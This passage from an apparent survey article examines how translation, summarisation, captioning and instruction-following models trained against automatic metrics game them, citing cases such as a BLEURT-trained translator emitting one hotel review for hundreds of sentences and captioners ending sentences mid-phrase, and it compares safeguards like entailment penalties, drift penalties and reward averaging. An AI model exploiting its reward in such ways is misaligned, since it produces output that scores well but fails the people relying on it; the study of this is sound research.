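The step from the phrase-based system to the first neural ensemble added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02, which is too small a drop to suggest harm. The researchers offer as explanations the small sample, the small gain in BLEU and a possible mismatch between BLEU and what raters value. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but after it the researchers doubted the method enough to leave it out of their tests on Google's production data.

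Some of the BLEU gain could also be achieved without reinforcement learning, by correcting beam search for its preference for short translations and for source words left untranslated. On development sentences, these two corrections raised the cross-entropy model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but raised the score after reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8 once both models had the corrections. The researchers attribute this to the model having already learned from the reward not to translate too little or too much.

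### One translation for every sentence

BLEURT is a learned metric, a language model trained on human ratings to judge how well a translation matches a reference. It agrees with people better than BLEU does. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a translation model is trained on such metrics.

They used minimum risk training, which is closely related to REINFORCE. For each source sentence, the program generates 12 candidate translations by beam search, scores them, and adjusts the model to raise their probability-weighted average score. The table shows how much scores changed for English to German by the time each reward peaked. COMET is another metric learned from human ratings, and BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds the text.

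| Reward | Change in the reward itself | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

(A fall of more than 100 percent means that the score became negative.)

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences it wrote the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff and contains the invented word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". For another 386 it wrote a version that differs by one capital letter. BLEURT scores this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The model trained on BARTScore, translating from German to English, often repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

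Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the training data, which contains many hotel reviews. A model easily generates sentences that resemble frequent training examples, so one can appear among the 12 candidates for an unrelated source. If BLEURT scores that sentence too highly, training makes the model generate it more often. Training on BLEURT went well for translation into English, where COMET also rose, but collapsed for translation from English.

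Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to mix in cross-entropy, which worked best when it made up 40 or 60 percent of the objective. The other was to average BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With either average as the reward, the model again gave practically every test sentence its own translation. Yan and colleagues report no human ratings. The collapse is obvious without them, since a hotel review is clearly not a translation of unrelated text, but the only evidence that the repaired models translate well is that other metrics rose or held steady.

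An n-gram metric such as BLEU could hardly give the hotel text a high score, because the text shares almost no phrases with an unrelated reference. BLEURT scored it highly, even though it agrees with people better than BLEU does on ordinary translations.

### The 2025 translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest in which people judge the leading systems. The 2025 contest compared 60 systems, too many for people to evaluate them all, so the organisers first combined several automatic metrics into a ranking called AutoRank. For most languages, AutoRank used three learned metrics and two language models as judges.

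Tencent entered Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give its reward as

$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek}$$

XCOMET is a newer relative of COMET, and the last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The team trained the translation model with GRPO and a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They then used the same reward to train a second model, which reads five candidate translations and selects or writes a final one. AutoRank also included a version of XCOMET, along with two judge models that worked much like the DeepSeek score.

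In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that they might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs, the same count that The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported for Tencent's models.

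The human results followed in November. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows eight of the pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking. The last column gives the range of places within which the scores are not statistically distinguishable, counting the human translation as an entry.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine score | Place according to people |
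|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Human evaluators judged 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had led the automatic ranking in 15 of them, but the evaluators put it in a tie for first place in only two, Italian and Korean. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14.

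In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest that the training signal may explain the difference. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidates. The Arabic result has a more specific cause, which is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The organisers note that metrics that don't take the target language into account would probably miss this.

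The human scores suggest that AutoRank overstated the Tencent model's quality relative to other systems, and neither combining three rewards nor penalising drift prevented this. The scores don't establish that reinforcement learning made the translations worse, because nobody rated the model as it was before that stage. It was still the best system in 10 language pairs among systems limited to open models of up to 20 billion parameters.

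At the same conference, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) reported a better outcome in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*. They also tuned a translation model on a learned estimate of quality, using pairs of better and worse translations, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

### Summaries that people find hard to read

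The clearest evidence that training on an n-gram metric can lower human ratings comes from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. They trained one version with cross-entropy, another with self-critical training that used ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third with a mixture of both objectives. Five Mechanical Turk workers then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well they captured the important content).

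| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | **41.16** | **39.08** | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | **7.04** | **7.45** |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. The most common fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end of the summary, which resemble the fragments that captioners end their captions with. The ROUGE-L formula doesn't account for whether a sentence is finished.

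With the mixture, readability recovered to slightly above that of the cross-entropy model, but the gain in ROUGE-L shrank from 3.6 points to 1.4. Cross-entropy had a weight of only 0.0016 in the mixture, against 0.9984 for the reward. The imbalance is smaller in practice, because the self-critical part of each update is often small and changes sign from one sample to the next, while cross-entropy always pushes towards complete human sentences, so its effect accumulates. Google's translation system had a similar safeguard, which may be one reason why its raters saw no harm.

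In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled several summaries of each post from a model trained by ordinary imitation, then kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or the reward model, a method called best-of-n sampling. As the number of candidates grew, human approval peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, for summaries chosen by ROUGE than for those chosen by the reward model.

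This experiment used no reinforcement learning, so the early peak comes from ROUGE itself and not from unstable training. It also includes human judgements at several levels of optimisation, which the captioning studies lack.

ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the human judges on about 57 percent of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50 percent, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback. The human ratings of captioners suggested that CIDEr also becomes less useful as captioners improve.

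For the main comparison, Stiennon and colleagues used the reward model in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Too much optimisation against the learned reward also made the summaries worse by human judgement, even as the reward model's predicted scores kept rising.

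### Sounds described in words

Audio captioning is the closest relative of image captioning, because it borrowed both the metrics and the training method. A model listens to a recording and writes a sentence about it. Xu, Dinkel and colleagues (2020), in *The SJTU Submission for DCASE2020 Task 6*, describe an early system for DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), an annual challenge. The dataset, Clotho, has 4,981 recordings of 15 to 30 seconds with five human captions each. After cross-entropy training, they applied SCST with CIDEr as the reward:

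| Metric | Cross-entropy | After training on CIDEr | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.192 | 0.280 | 46% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.086 | 0.146 | 70% |
| SPICE | 0.083 | 0.099 | 19% |
| METEOR | 0.133 | 0.149 | 12% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.314 | 0.352 | 12% |

All the metrics rose, and BLEU-4 rose by a larger proportion than the reward. The gains were broader than those of most image captioners, perhaps because this model started out much weaker. Its CIDEr score of 0.192 is 19.2 on the scale used for COCO, where cross-entropy models score 90 or more, although the datasets differ.

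Xu and colleagues print two of their model's captions, which are complete and correct but general. For one recording, people mentioned a tractor or lawn mower and a "heavily vibrating engine", while the model wrote "a machine is running while people are talking in the background". The researchers attribute the lack of detail partly to the limited information in the audio and partly to training on CIDEr. They didn't ask people to rate the captions.

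Mei, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported a bigger problem in *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System with Transfer and Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a later DCASE entry that took third place in that year's challenge. They found that reinforcement learning raised the scores but could harm the quality of the captions. At the time, the challenge ranked systems by SPIDEr, which combines CIDEr and SPICE. Neither metric checks grammar directly, so a system could rank higher with faulty sentences.

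The remedy came from FENSE, a metric that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*. FENSE compares a caption's meaning with that of the references and adds a separate error detector, a small language model trained to recognise faults such as unfinished endings, repeated events and missing verbs. In 2023 the DCASE organisers added this detector to SPIDEr and ranked systems by the resulting metric, SPIDEr-FL (FL stands for fluency). If the detector finds an error, SPIDEr-FL gives the caption a tenth of its SPIDEr score.

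When Hu and colleagues trained image captioners without the end-of-sentence token, half the captions broke off, and CIDEr-D rose by less than 2 percent. A rule like SPIDEr-FL's, with a detector that caught every fragment, would lower the same captioners' scores by about 45 percent, far outweighing the gain that used to move them up the rankings. But the rule only penalises faults the detector recognises, so a fluent caption about the wrong sound is still scored by SPIDEr alone.

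In 2024 the challenge switched to ranking systems by FENSE, which removed n-gram matching from the ranking entirely. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* that BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr correlate poorly with human judgement of audio captions, and they instead train on a reward learned from human choices.

### When BLEU works as a reward

*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports success using BLEU, the oldest of these metrics, to train language models to follow general instructions, such as answering a question or writing a story. The method selects instructions that the model handles badly and trains on them with GRPO, using the BLEU score between the model's answer and a reference answer as the reward. The comparison models were trained either on a learned reward model or by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the reference answers directly, as cross-entropy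 training does.

The researchers worried most about creative tasks, where many different answers are good and a single reference covers only one. On such tasks, the versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Training | Score on creative tasks |
|---|---|
| BLEU reward | 66.7 |
| Learned reward model | 67.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.4 |

The BLEU-trained model came within half a point of the model trained on a learned reward and scored 6.3 points higher than the one trained by imitation. The two kinds of reward also gave similar results on the general benchmarks, where language models act as judges. People who compared the answers also found the BLEU-trained model's about as good as those of the model trained on a learned reward. Their comparison is a useful check because judge models might give higher scores to answers just for resembling the references,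 which often come from other language models.

*BLEUBERI* also includes a control with random rewards, which is missing from the studies in which people rated captioners. Random rewards produced no meaningful gain in instruction following, so the improvement came from the information in BLEU and not merely from making the model more certain of the words it already tended to choose.

The high quality of the references probably helped, and they worked well even when language models had written all of them. Two language models' answers are likely to share more phrases than two people's stories do, which may be why BLEU was a useful reward here but not in the visual storytelling study, where people had written the references.

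Length may also matter. An image caption has about ten words, so two surplus words such as "in the" can noticeably raise its score. In a 300-word answer, they make up less than 1 percent of the text, and a model can gain much more by getting the content and structure right. BLEU also lacks the rarity weights that supplied most of the reward for the fragment in the surfing example. *BLEUBERI* didn't vary length or weighting separately, so these explanations are plausible but untested. Length alone can't prevent the problem, since the news summaries were several sentences long and still ended in truncated sentences.

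The researchers also deliberately started with base models, which had learned from large amounts of text but had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Such a model can write fluently but has much to learn about what a good answer looks like. It can learn this by matching good references, even if BLEU is a crude measure of the details. Google's translation model, by contrast, had already learned its task from 36 million sentence pairs before training on its reward began, so it had less to learn from an n-gram metric. The study's success therefore doesn't show that BLEU would keep improving a model that already answers well. ROUGE scores matched human judgements less closely as summaries improved, which is a reason to doubt that BLEU would.

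## Can an n-gram reward be made safe to optimise?

*BLEUBERI* used BLEU as a reward without changing its formula, but captioning researchers usually found that CIDEr needed changes or safeguards. Some changed the metric by counting the end-of-sentence token or by replacing the length penalty, as in CIDEr-R. Others kept the metric and added a safeguard to the reward or to the training.

### A penalty for captions that don't follow from a reference

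A caption can share most of its words with a reference and still get the main fact wrong. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, give examples that their video captioner produced during training:

| Sampled caption | What the reference has instead | CIDEr | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man and a whale are swimming in a pool | a woman, not a whale | 192.5 | 0.02 |
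| a dog is jumping in cucumbers | snow | 126.2 | 0.03 |
| a panda is eating some fried | bamboo | 256.8 | 0.14 |

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The last column is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reference entails the caption. Pasunuru and Bansal subtract a penalty from the reward when this probability, Ent, is low:

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if Ent} < \beta \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

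Each video has 20 to 40 references, and Ent is the highest probability for any of them. The threshold β is 0.33. The penalty λ is roughly the average CIDEr score of the cross-entropy model, which is 0.45 on MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 clips.

The penalty discourages guessing. In the surfing example, naming a place raised the expected reward whenever the guess had more than a 29 percent chance of being right. If a wrong place also carried a 1-point penalty, the guess would need a 57 percent chance.

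On MSR-VTT, training on CIDEnt raised every metric slightly above the level that training on CIDEr had reached:

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | CIDEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 27.7 | 38.6 | 34.4 |
| CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 28.2 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Pasunuru and Bansal also had people compare captions for 250 clips. Raters judged the CIDEr-trained model's caption more relevant than the cross-entropy model's in 21.6 percent of cases and less relevant in 13.6 percent, with no difference in the rest. They judged the CIDEnt model's caption more relevant than the CIDEr model's in 18.4 percent of cases and less relevant in 11.6 percent. Readability hardly differed in either comparison. The reported p-values are below 0.02 and 0.03, but a two-sided sign test on the same counts gives about 0.04 and 0.06. The human results therefore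 support plain CIDEr training at least as strongly as they support the entailment penalty.

The two reward-trained models also gave different weights to the cross-entropy term in their objectives, 0.001 for the CIDEnt model and 0.0005 for the other. The extra cross-entropy probably doesn't explain the CIDEnt model's gain, because on a second dataset, YouTube2Text, that model had the smaller cross-entropy weight and people still found its captions more relevant, by 13.6 to 8.4 percent.

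The entailment penalty did not make up for a worse metric. Training on BLEU raised BLEU scores, but people rated the captions below those of the cross-entropy model, with or without the penalty.

Because the penalty is a fixed amount, a wrong caption can keep a high reward. The caption with the whale would still score 117.5 after the larger penalty of 75 points that Pasunuru and Bansal used on YouTube2Text. That is well above the average score of any of their models. The classifier also doesn't take the video as input, so a real detail that the references don't entail can incur the same penalty as an invented one.

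### A reward for identifying the image

An entailment penalty doesn't discourage generic captions, because a vague sentence follows from almost any reference. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, the study that asked workers to pick out the right picture, addresses this with a retrieval model. The model gives an image $I$ and a caption $c$ a similarity $s(I,c)$. The loss is large when the caption fits another image $I'$ about as well as its own, or when another caption $c'$ fits the image about as well:

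$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[\alpha + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[\alpha + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero, so the loss disappears once the correct pair leads every rival in the batch by the margin α = 0.2. The reward is

$$R(c,I) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda\, L(c,I)$$

The table shows how the weight λ affected the attention model on the validation images. Workers judged 300 pairs of pictures for each setting.

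| λ | CIDEr | Retrieval model picks the right image | At least 4 of 5 workers right | Different captions for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113.3 | 71.1% | 51.3% | 2,640 |
| 1 | 114.1 | 75.7% | 53.2% | 3,235 |
| 5 | 110.3 | 81.0% | 60.9% | 4,089 |
| 10 | 105.5 | 83.7% | 65.1% | 4,471 |

With λ = 1, the captions became more varied and CIDEr also rose slightly. Larger weights helped people more but made the sentences less fluent. With λ = 10, the model produced "a lit building with a clock tower at night at night" and "a dirty bathroom with a toilet and a dirty". The retrieval model doesn't penalise this repetition, since repeating a distinctive word doesn't make the image harder to find. The researchers judged the loss of fluency themselves and didn't have people rate it.

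The captioner also seems to have learned to exploit the retrieval model. On the test images, the retrieval model chose correctly for 74.3 percent of human captions and 79.8 percent of captions from the model with λ = 10, but workers did much better with the human captions. Much as with CIDEr, the optimised captions scored higher than human ones on the automatic measure but were less useful to people.

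The researchers had checked for overfitting with a second retrieval model that wasn't used to train the captioner. It gave almost the same results, 74.1 and 79.1 percent. But it had the same design as the first, so it probably missed the same errors.

### Only familiar phrases

Guo and colleagues, whose SCST models left nearly half their captions unfinished, didn't change the reward. They limited the words that the captioner could choose. They collected every 4-gram that occurs at least five times in COCO's training captions. At each step, the captioner may choose a word only if it forms one of these 4-grams with the three words before it. With $\alpha_t(w) = 1$ for permitted words and 0 for all others, the new probabilities are

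$$p'_t(w) = \frac{\alpha_t(w)\, p_t(w)}{\sum_v \alpha_t(v)\, p_t(v)}$$

(The printed formula instead applies a softmax to the product of $\alpha_t$ and $p_t$, which would leave forbidden words with a positive probability, contrary to the description.)

This cut the average number of available words from more than 9,000 to 56, and training took about half as long. It also removed the fragments. If the end token counts as a word, a caption can't stop after "with a", because people almost never end a caption there.

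Guo and colleagues also tried a small neural language model in place of the list of 4-grams. It judges each word from the whole sentence so far, and the captioner may choose only words above a minimum probability. The results for the captioner with attention were:

| Version | CIDEr | METEOR | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.1 | 24.8 | 0% |
| SCST | 105.7 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| SCST, endings deleted afterwards | 100.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
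| SCST with 4-gram limit | 102.0 | 25.6 | 0% |
| SCST with language model limit | 105.9 | 25.4 | 0% |

With the language model, the captioner kept all of its CIDEr gain and produced no fragments. Some of that may be because the new versions also sampled ten captions for each image and learned from the best one. On COCO's official server, where 72.7 percent of the plain SCST model's captions were broken, both limits eliminated the fragments but lowered CIDEr from 109.3 to between 104 and 105.

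The captioner still wrote mostly new captions under the 4-gram limit. On average, 77.8 percent of its captions did not appear in the training data, compared with 59.3 percent for plain SCST.

A limit on phrases can't rule out false statements, because "sitting on a bench" is a familiar phrase whether or not the picture shows a bench. A 4-gram limit also can't stop a caption from repeating a phrase a few words later. And it excludes any 4-gram that occurs fewer than five times, even when an accurate caption needs unusual wording.

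### A reward for passing as human

A list of permitted phrases is fixed, but a discriminator can keep learning as the captioner changes. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Captioning with Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, add its verdict to the metric:

$$r = \lambda\, D(c \mid I) + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CIDEr-D}(c)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the caption for this image. The researchers train the discriminator much as Dognin and colleagues did, in alternation with the captioner.

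With λ = 0, which is ordinary SCST, CIDEr was 120.1. It rose to 123.2 with λ = 0.3, then fell to 116.9 with λ = 0.7 and 111.6 when the discriminator was the only reward. SPICE followed the same pattern, peaking at 22.1. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose λ on the test images and took the λ = 0 score from an earlier publication instead of training that model themselves. When they trained two other captioners with and without the discriminator, it raised CIDEr by 1.0 and 2.3 points.

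The printed captions show fewer odd relations between objects when training includes a discriminator. Plain SCST put two giraffes next to "a city in the water", while one version with a discriminator put the city in the background. In another example, "a bag of items and other items on a table" became "a purse and other items laid out on a wooden table".

A discriminator can discourage any fault that distinguishes machine captions from human ones, including fragments and invented objects, but only if it learns to recognise the fault. Chen and colleagues did not ask people to rate the captions. The best evidence from human ratings for this safeguard comes from Dognin and colleagues, whose raters scored a captioner trained on a discriminator and CIDEr above one trained on CIDEr alone.

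### Keeping the reference captions in training

Adding a cross-entropy loss on the reference captions can also restrain the model directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this as a defence against over-optimisation. In captioning, it also preserved some variety.

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, thought that simply adding the two losses was not enough. Their paper is the source of an often-cited example of metric gaming, "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". That caption scored 148 on CIDEr, while a human-written caption, "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat", scored 139.

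They argue that the two losses pull the network's weights in different directions, so following the sum leads to a compromise that is good for neither. Their alternative borrows from meta-learning, which looks for weights that adapt quickly to several tasks. Let $L_1$ be the loss on reference captions and $L_2$ the negative of the expected reward, here CIDEr plus SPICE. The method first takes a trial step for each task separately:

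$$\theta'_1 = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta) \qquad \theta'_2 = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_2(\theta)$$

It then calculates the gradients at these two trial points and uses both to update the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\big(\lambda \nabla L_1(\theta'_1) + \nabla L_2(\theta'_2)\big)$$

This simplified version, used to save computation, is still a weighted sum of two gradients. It differs from ordinary mixing only in calculating each gradient one trial step ahead. As the step size α approaches zero, the two methods become identical.

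| Training | CIDEr | SPICE | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions only | 110.2 | 20.3 | 55.6% |
| CIDEr + SPICE reward | 120.4 | 21.3 | 38.9% |
| Both losses added | 119.3 | 21.2 | 42.6% |
| Meta-learning | 121.0 | 21.7 | 56.9% |

The last three rows differ little in CIDEr and SPICE. The apparent benefit is much larger in the last column, which ranks the images by the captioner's own probabilities. The loss $L_1$ trains these same probabilities, because it also lowers the probability of captions that belong to other images. When Honda and colleagues tested this with a separate retrieval model, SCST made captions at most slightly harder to match to their images. The recovery from 38.9 to 56.9 percent may therefore reflect a change in the captioner's probabilities more than an improvement in its captions.

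For one photograph, the model trained on the sum of both losses wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a", and the meta-learning model completed the sentence with "shower". Li and colleagues didn't count how many captions still ended mid-sentence after meta-learning, and they didn't ask people to rate the captions.

### How the safeguards compare

The table compares each safeguard with metric training of a similar captioner without it. The CIDEr scores are comparable only within a row.

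| Safeguard | Main target | CIDEr without → with | Human evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment penalty (Pasunuru and Bansal) | Wrong objects and actions | 51.0 → 51.7 | More relevant in 18.4% of cases, less in 11.6% | Generic captions, and a penalty on true details missing from the references |
| Retrieval term, λ = 1 (*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*) | Generic captions | 126.0 → 127.7 | Right picture found by at least 4 of 5: 56.0% → 61.7% | Clumsy or broken sentences |
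| 4-gram limit (Guo and colleagues) | Broken endings | 105.7 → 102.0 | Preferred by 400 votes to 251 | Wrong objects, and a ban on rare phrases |
| Discriminator (Chen and colleagues) | Unnatural captions | 120.1 → 123.2 | None in this study | Faults that the discriminator misses |
| Meta-learning (Li and colleagues) | Broken endings, generic captions | 120.4 → 121.0 | None | Unknown share of broken endings |

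The 4-gram limit has the clearest effect on the fault it targets, because it makes that fault impossible rather than penalising it. It is also the only safeguard in the table that lowered CIDEr.

CIDEr rose in the other four rows, which is surprising because a second objective should draw the model away from the first. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* suggests that the extra term helps training escape poor solutions. If so, training on CIDEr alone had not yet found the captions that score highest on CIDEr, and a safeguard that works at this level of optimisation might fail when the model is optimised further.

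### When do the flaws of several rewards cancel?

Three of these safeguards add a second score to CIDEr, as SPIDEr does with SPICE. The hope is that a caption that games one score will do badly on the other. Whether this works depends on the weight $w$ of the second score.

Suppose a generic caption beats a specific one by $a$ on CIDEr but loses by $b$ on the second score. If the second score has weight $w$, the sum favours the specific caption only if $w > a/b$. Suppose also that a repetitive caption beats a fluent one by $c$ on the second score but loses by $d$ on CIDEr. The sum favours the fluent caption only if $w < d/c$. A safe weight must lie between these limits for every such pair the model might write. If the generic caption requires a weight above 2 and the repetitive one a weight below 5, a weight of 3 works. If a repetitive caption for another image requires a weight below 1,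 no single weight is safe for all of these captions.

The retrieval experiments are consistent with this. With CIDEr, weights between 0.5 and 1.2 on the retrieval term gave similar improvements on the automatic metrics, while a weight of 10 led to repetition. With cross-entropy instead of CIDEr, the researchers had trouble finding any good weight, because training got stuck with small weights and the captions abruptly became less fluent with larger ones.

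If two metrics both score the worse caption higher, no positive weighting of them can correct the ranking. In Rohrbach and colleagues' example of the woman on the phone, the caption with the invented bench scored higher than the correct one on both CIDEr and SPICE, so every positively weighted sum of the two, including SPIDEr, also ranks it higher. METEOR scored the correct caption higher, but by so little that it would need more than 11 times CIDEr's weight to reverse the order. In Liu and colleagues' combined reward, METEOR had 5 times CIDEr's weight.

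Broken endings raised all four n-gram metrics for Guo and colleagues' SCST captions, so adding the other three to CIDEr with any positive weights can't correct this fault. Adding SPICE helps with some faults that CIDEr misses, but Li and colleagues' model still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a" after training on CIDEr plus SPICE.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general result about averaging rewards. They assume that the rewards are bounded and drawn independently from the same distribution, as when someone trains the same reward model repeatedly with different random seeds. As the number of rewards $n$ grows, the result of training on their average approaches the result of training on the distribution's mean reward, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The errors therefore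 cancel if the mean reward equals true quality, but the model still learns any bias that all the rewards share, however many are averaged.

The benefit of averaging shrinks quickly when errors are correlated. If each reward's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Averaging four equally noisy rewards with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.25 times that of a single reward. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging four rewards reduces it only to 0.70, and averaging a hundred only to about 0.60. Caption metrics aren't random draws from one distribution, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But metrics that compare n-grams with the same references are likely to have strongly correlated errors.

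Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found the same limit in experiments with language models. Combining several learned rewards reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the rewards made similar errors. Combinations worked better when the reward models were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training. The two retrieval models that both scored machine captions above human ones are a similar case in captioning.

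Even a small shared error can matter if optimisation is strong enough. When training maximises a reward $R$ minus a penalty of weight $\tau$ on drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible model gives a caption $c$ the probability

$$\pi(c) \propto \pi_0(c)\, e^{R(c)/\tau}$$

If a broken caption still scores 0.1 more than a good one after all the safeguards, its probability relative to the good caption rises by a factor of only 1.1 when τ = 1, but by a factor of 148 when τ = 0.02. Standard SCST has no such penalty, so nothing in its objective limits how far the model can exploit the difference.

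Instead of using a fixed sum, training can stop raising each score once it is no longer useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this on a model that writes the next line of a conversation, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. One reward was METEOR, and the other measured whether the line's intent, such as asking a question, matched that of a human reply. They judged quality by averaging other metrics for wording and variety. As training raised either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell. The best stopping point for each reward also depended on the level of the other, because the two are correlated.

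Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both rewards at their best levels. It adjusts each reward's weight during training, and the weight can become negative if the reward overshoots its target. The method scored higher on the quality average than a fixed weighted sum whose weights they had tuned over ten runs, and it was more stable when they trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results.

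The method needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find those levels. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic metrics for this too, so their results don't show that people would prefer the output. To set such a level for CIDEr, researchers would need human ratings of captions from several stages of training.

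## Does a learned reward or a model acting as judge remove the problem?

Researchers need human ratings to know how far to push CIDEr, so they could also train on those ratings. But reinforcement learning samples far more captions than people can rate. Most of the rewards that replaced n-gram counts therefore use a trained model to score captions, and that model makes its own errors.

### Captions that people have already rated

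*Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* used ratings from earlier evaluations at Google. For each of about 130,000 machine-generated captions, ten people had answered the question "Is this a good caption for the image?" The caption's reward was the average of their answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

SCST can't use such a collection directly, because it samples new captions and almost none of them would have a rating. The researchers instead drew captions from the collection and corrected for the difference. This is off-policy learning, which means that the samples don't come from the model being trained. The update for a caption $c$ of image $I$ is

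$$\frac{p_\theta(c \mid I)}{q(c \mid I)}\,\big(r(c \mid I) - b\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(c \mid I)$$

where $r$ is the human rating, $q$ is the probability of drawing this caption from the collection and the baseline $b$ is the collection's average rating. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the fraction keeps the update small for captions that the model would hardly ever write. The researchers mixed in cross-entropy training on 3.3 million captions from the web to prevent overfitting.

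New raters then judged captions for 1,000 other images. Six people rated each caption as good or bad. Three professional raters also compared it with the cross-entropy model's caption, on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better).

| Training | Rated good | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.2% | – | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, with 72,000 well-rated captions added | 66.7% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
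| Reward from a network that predicts ratings | 66.0% | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reward from the human ratings, off-policy | 68.4% | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The margin of error in the first column is about 0.6 points, so the gain in the last row is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Imitating the well-rated captions achieved little. The bad ratings probably mattered most, since they are the only part of the data that cross-entropy training can't use.

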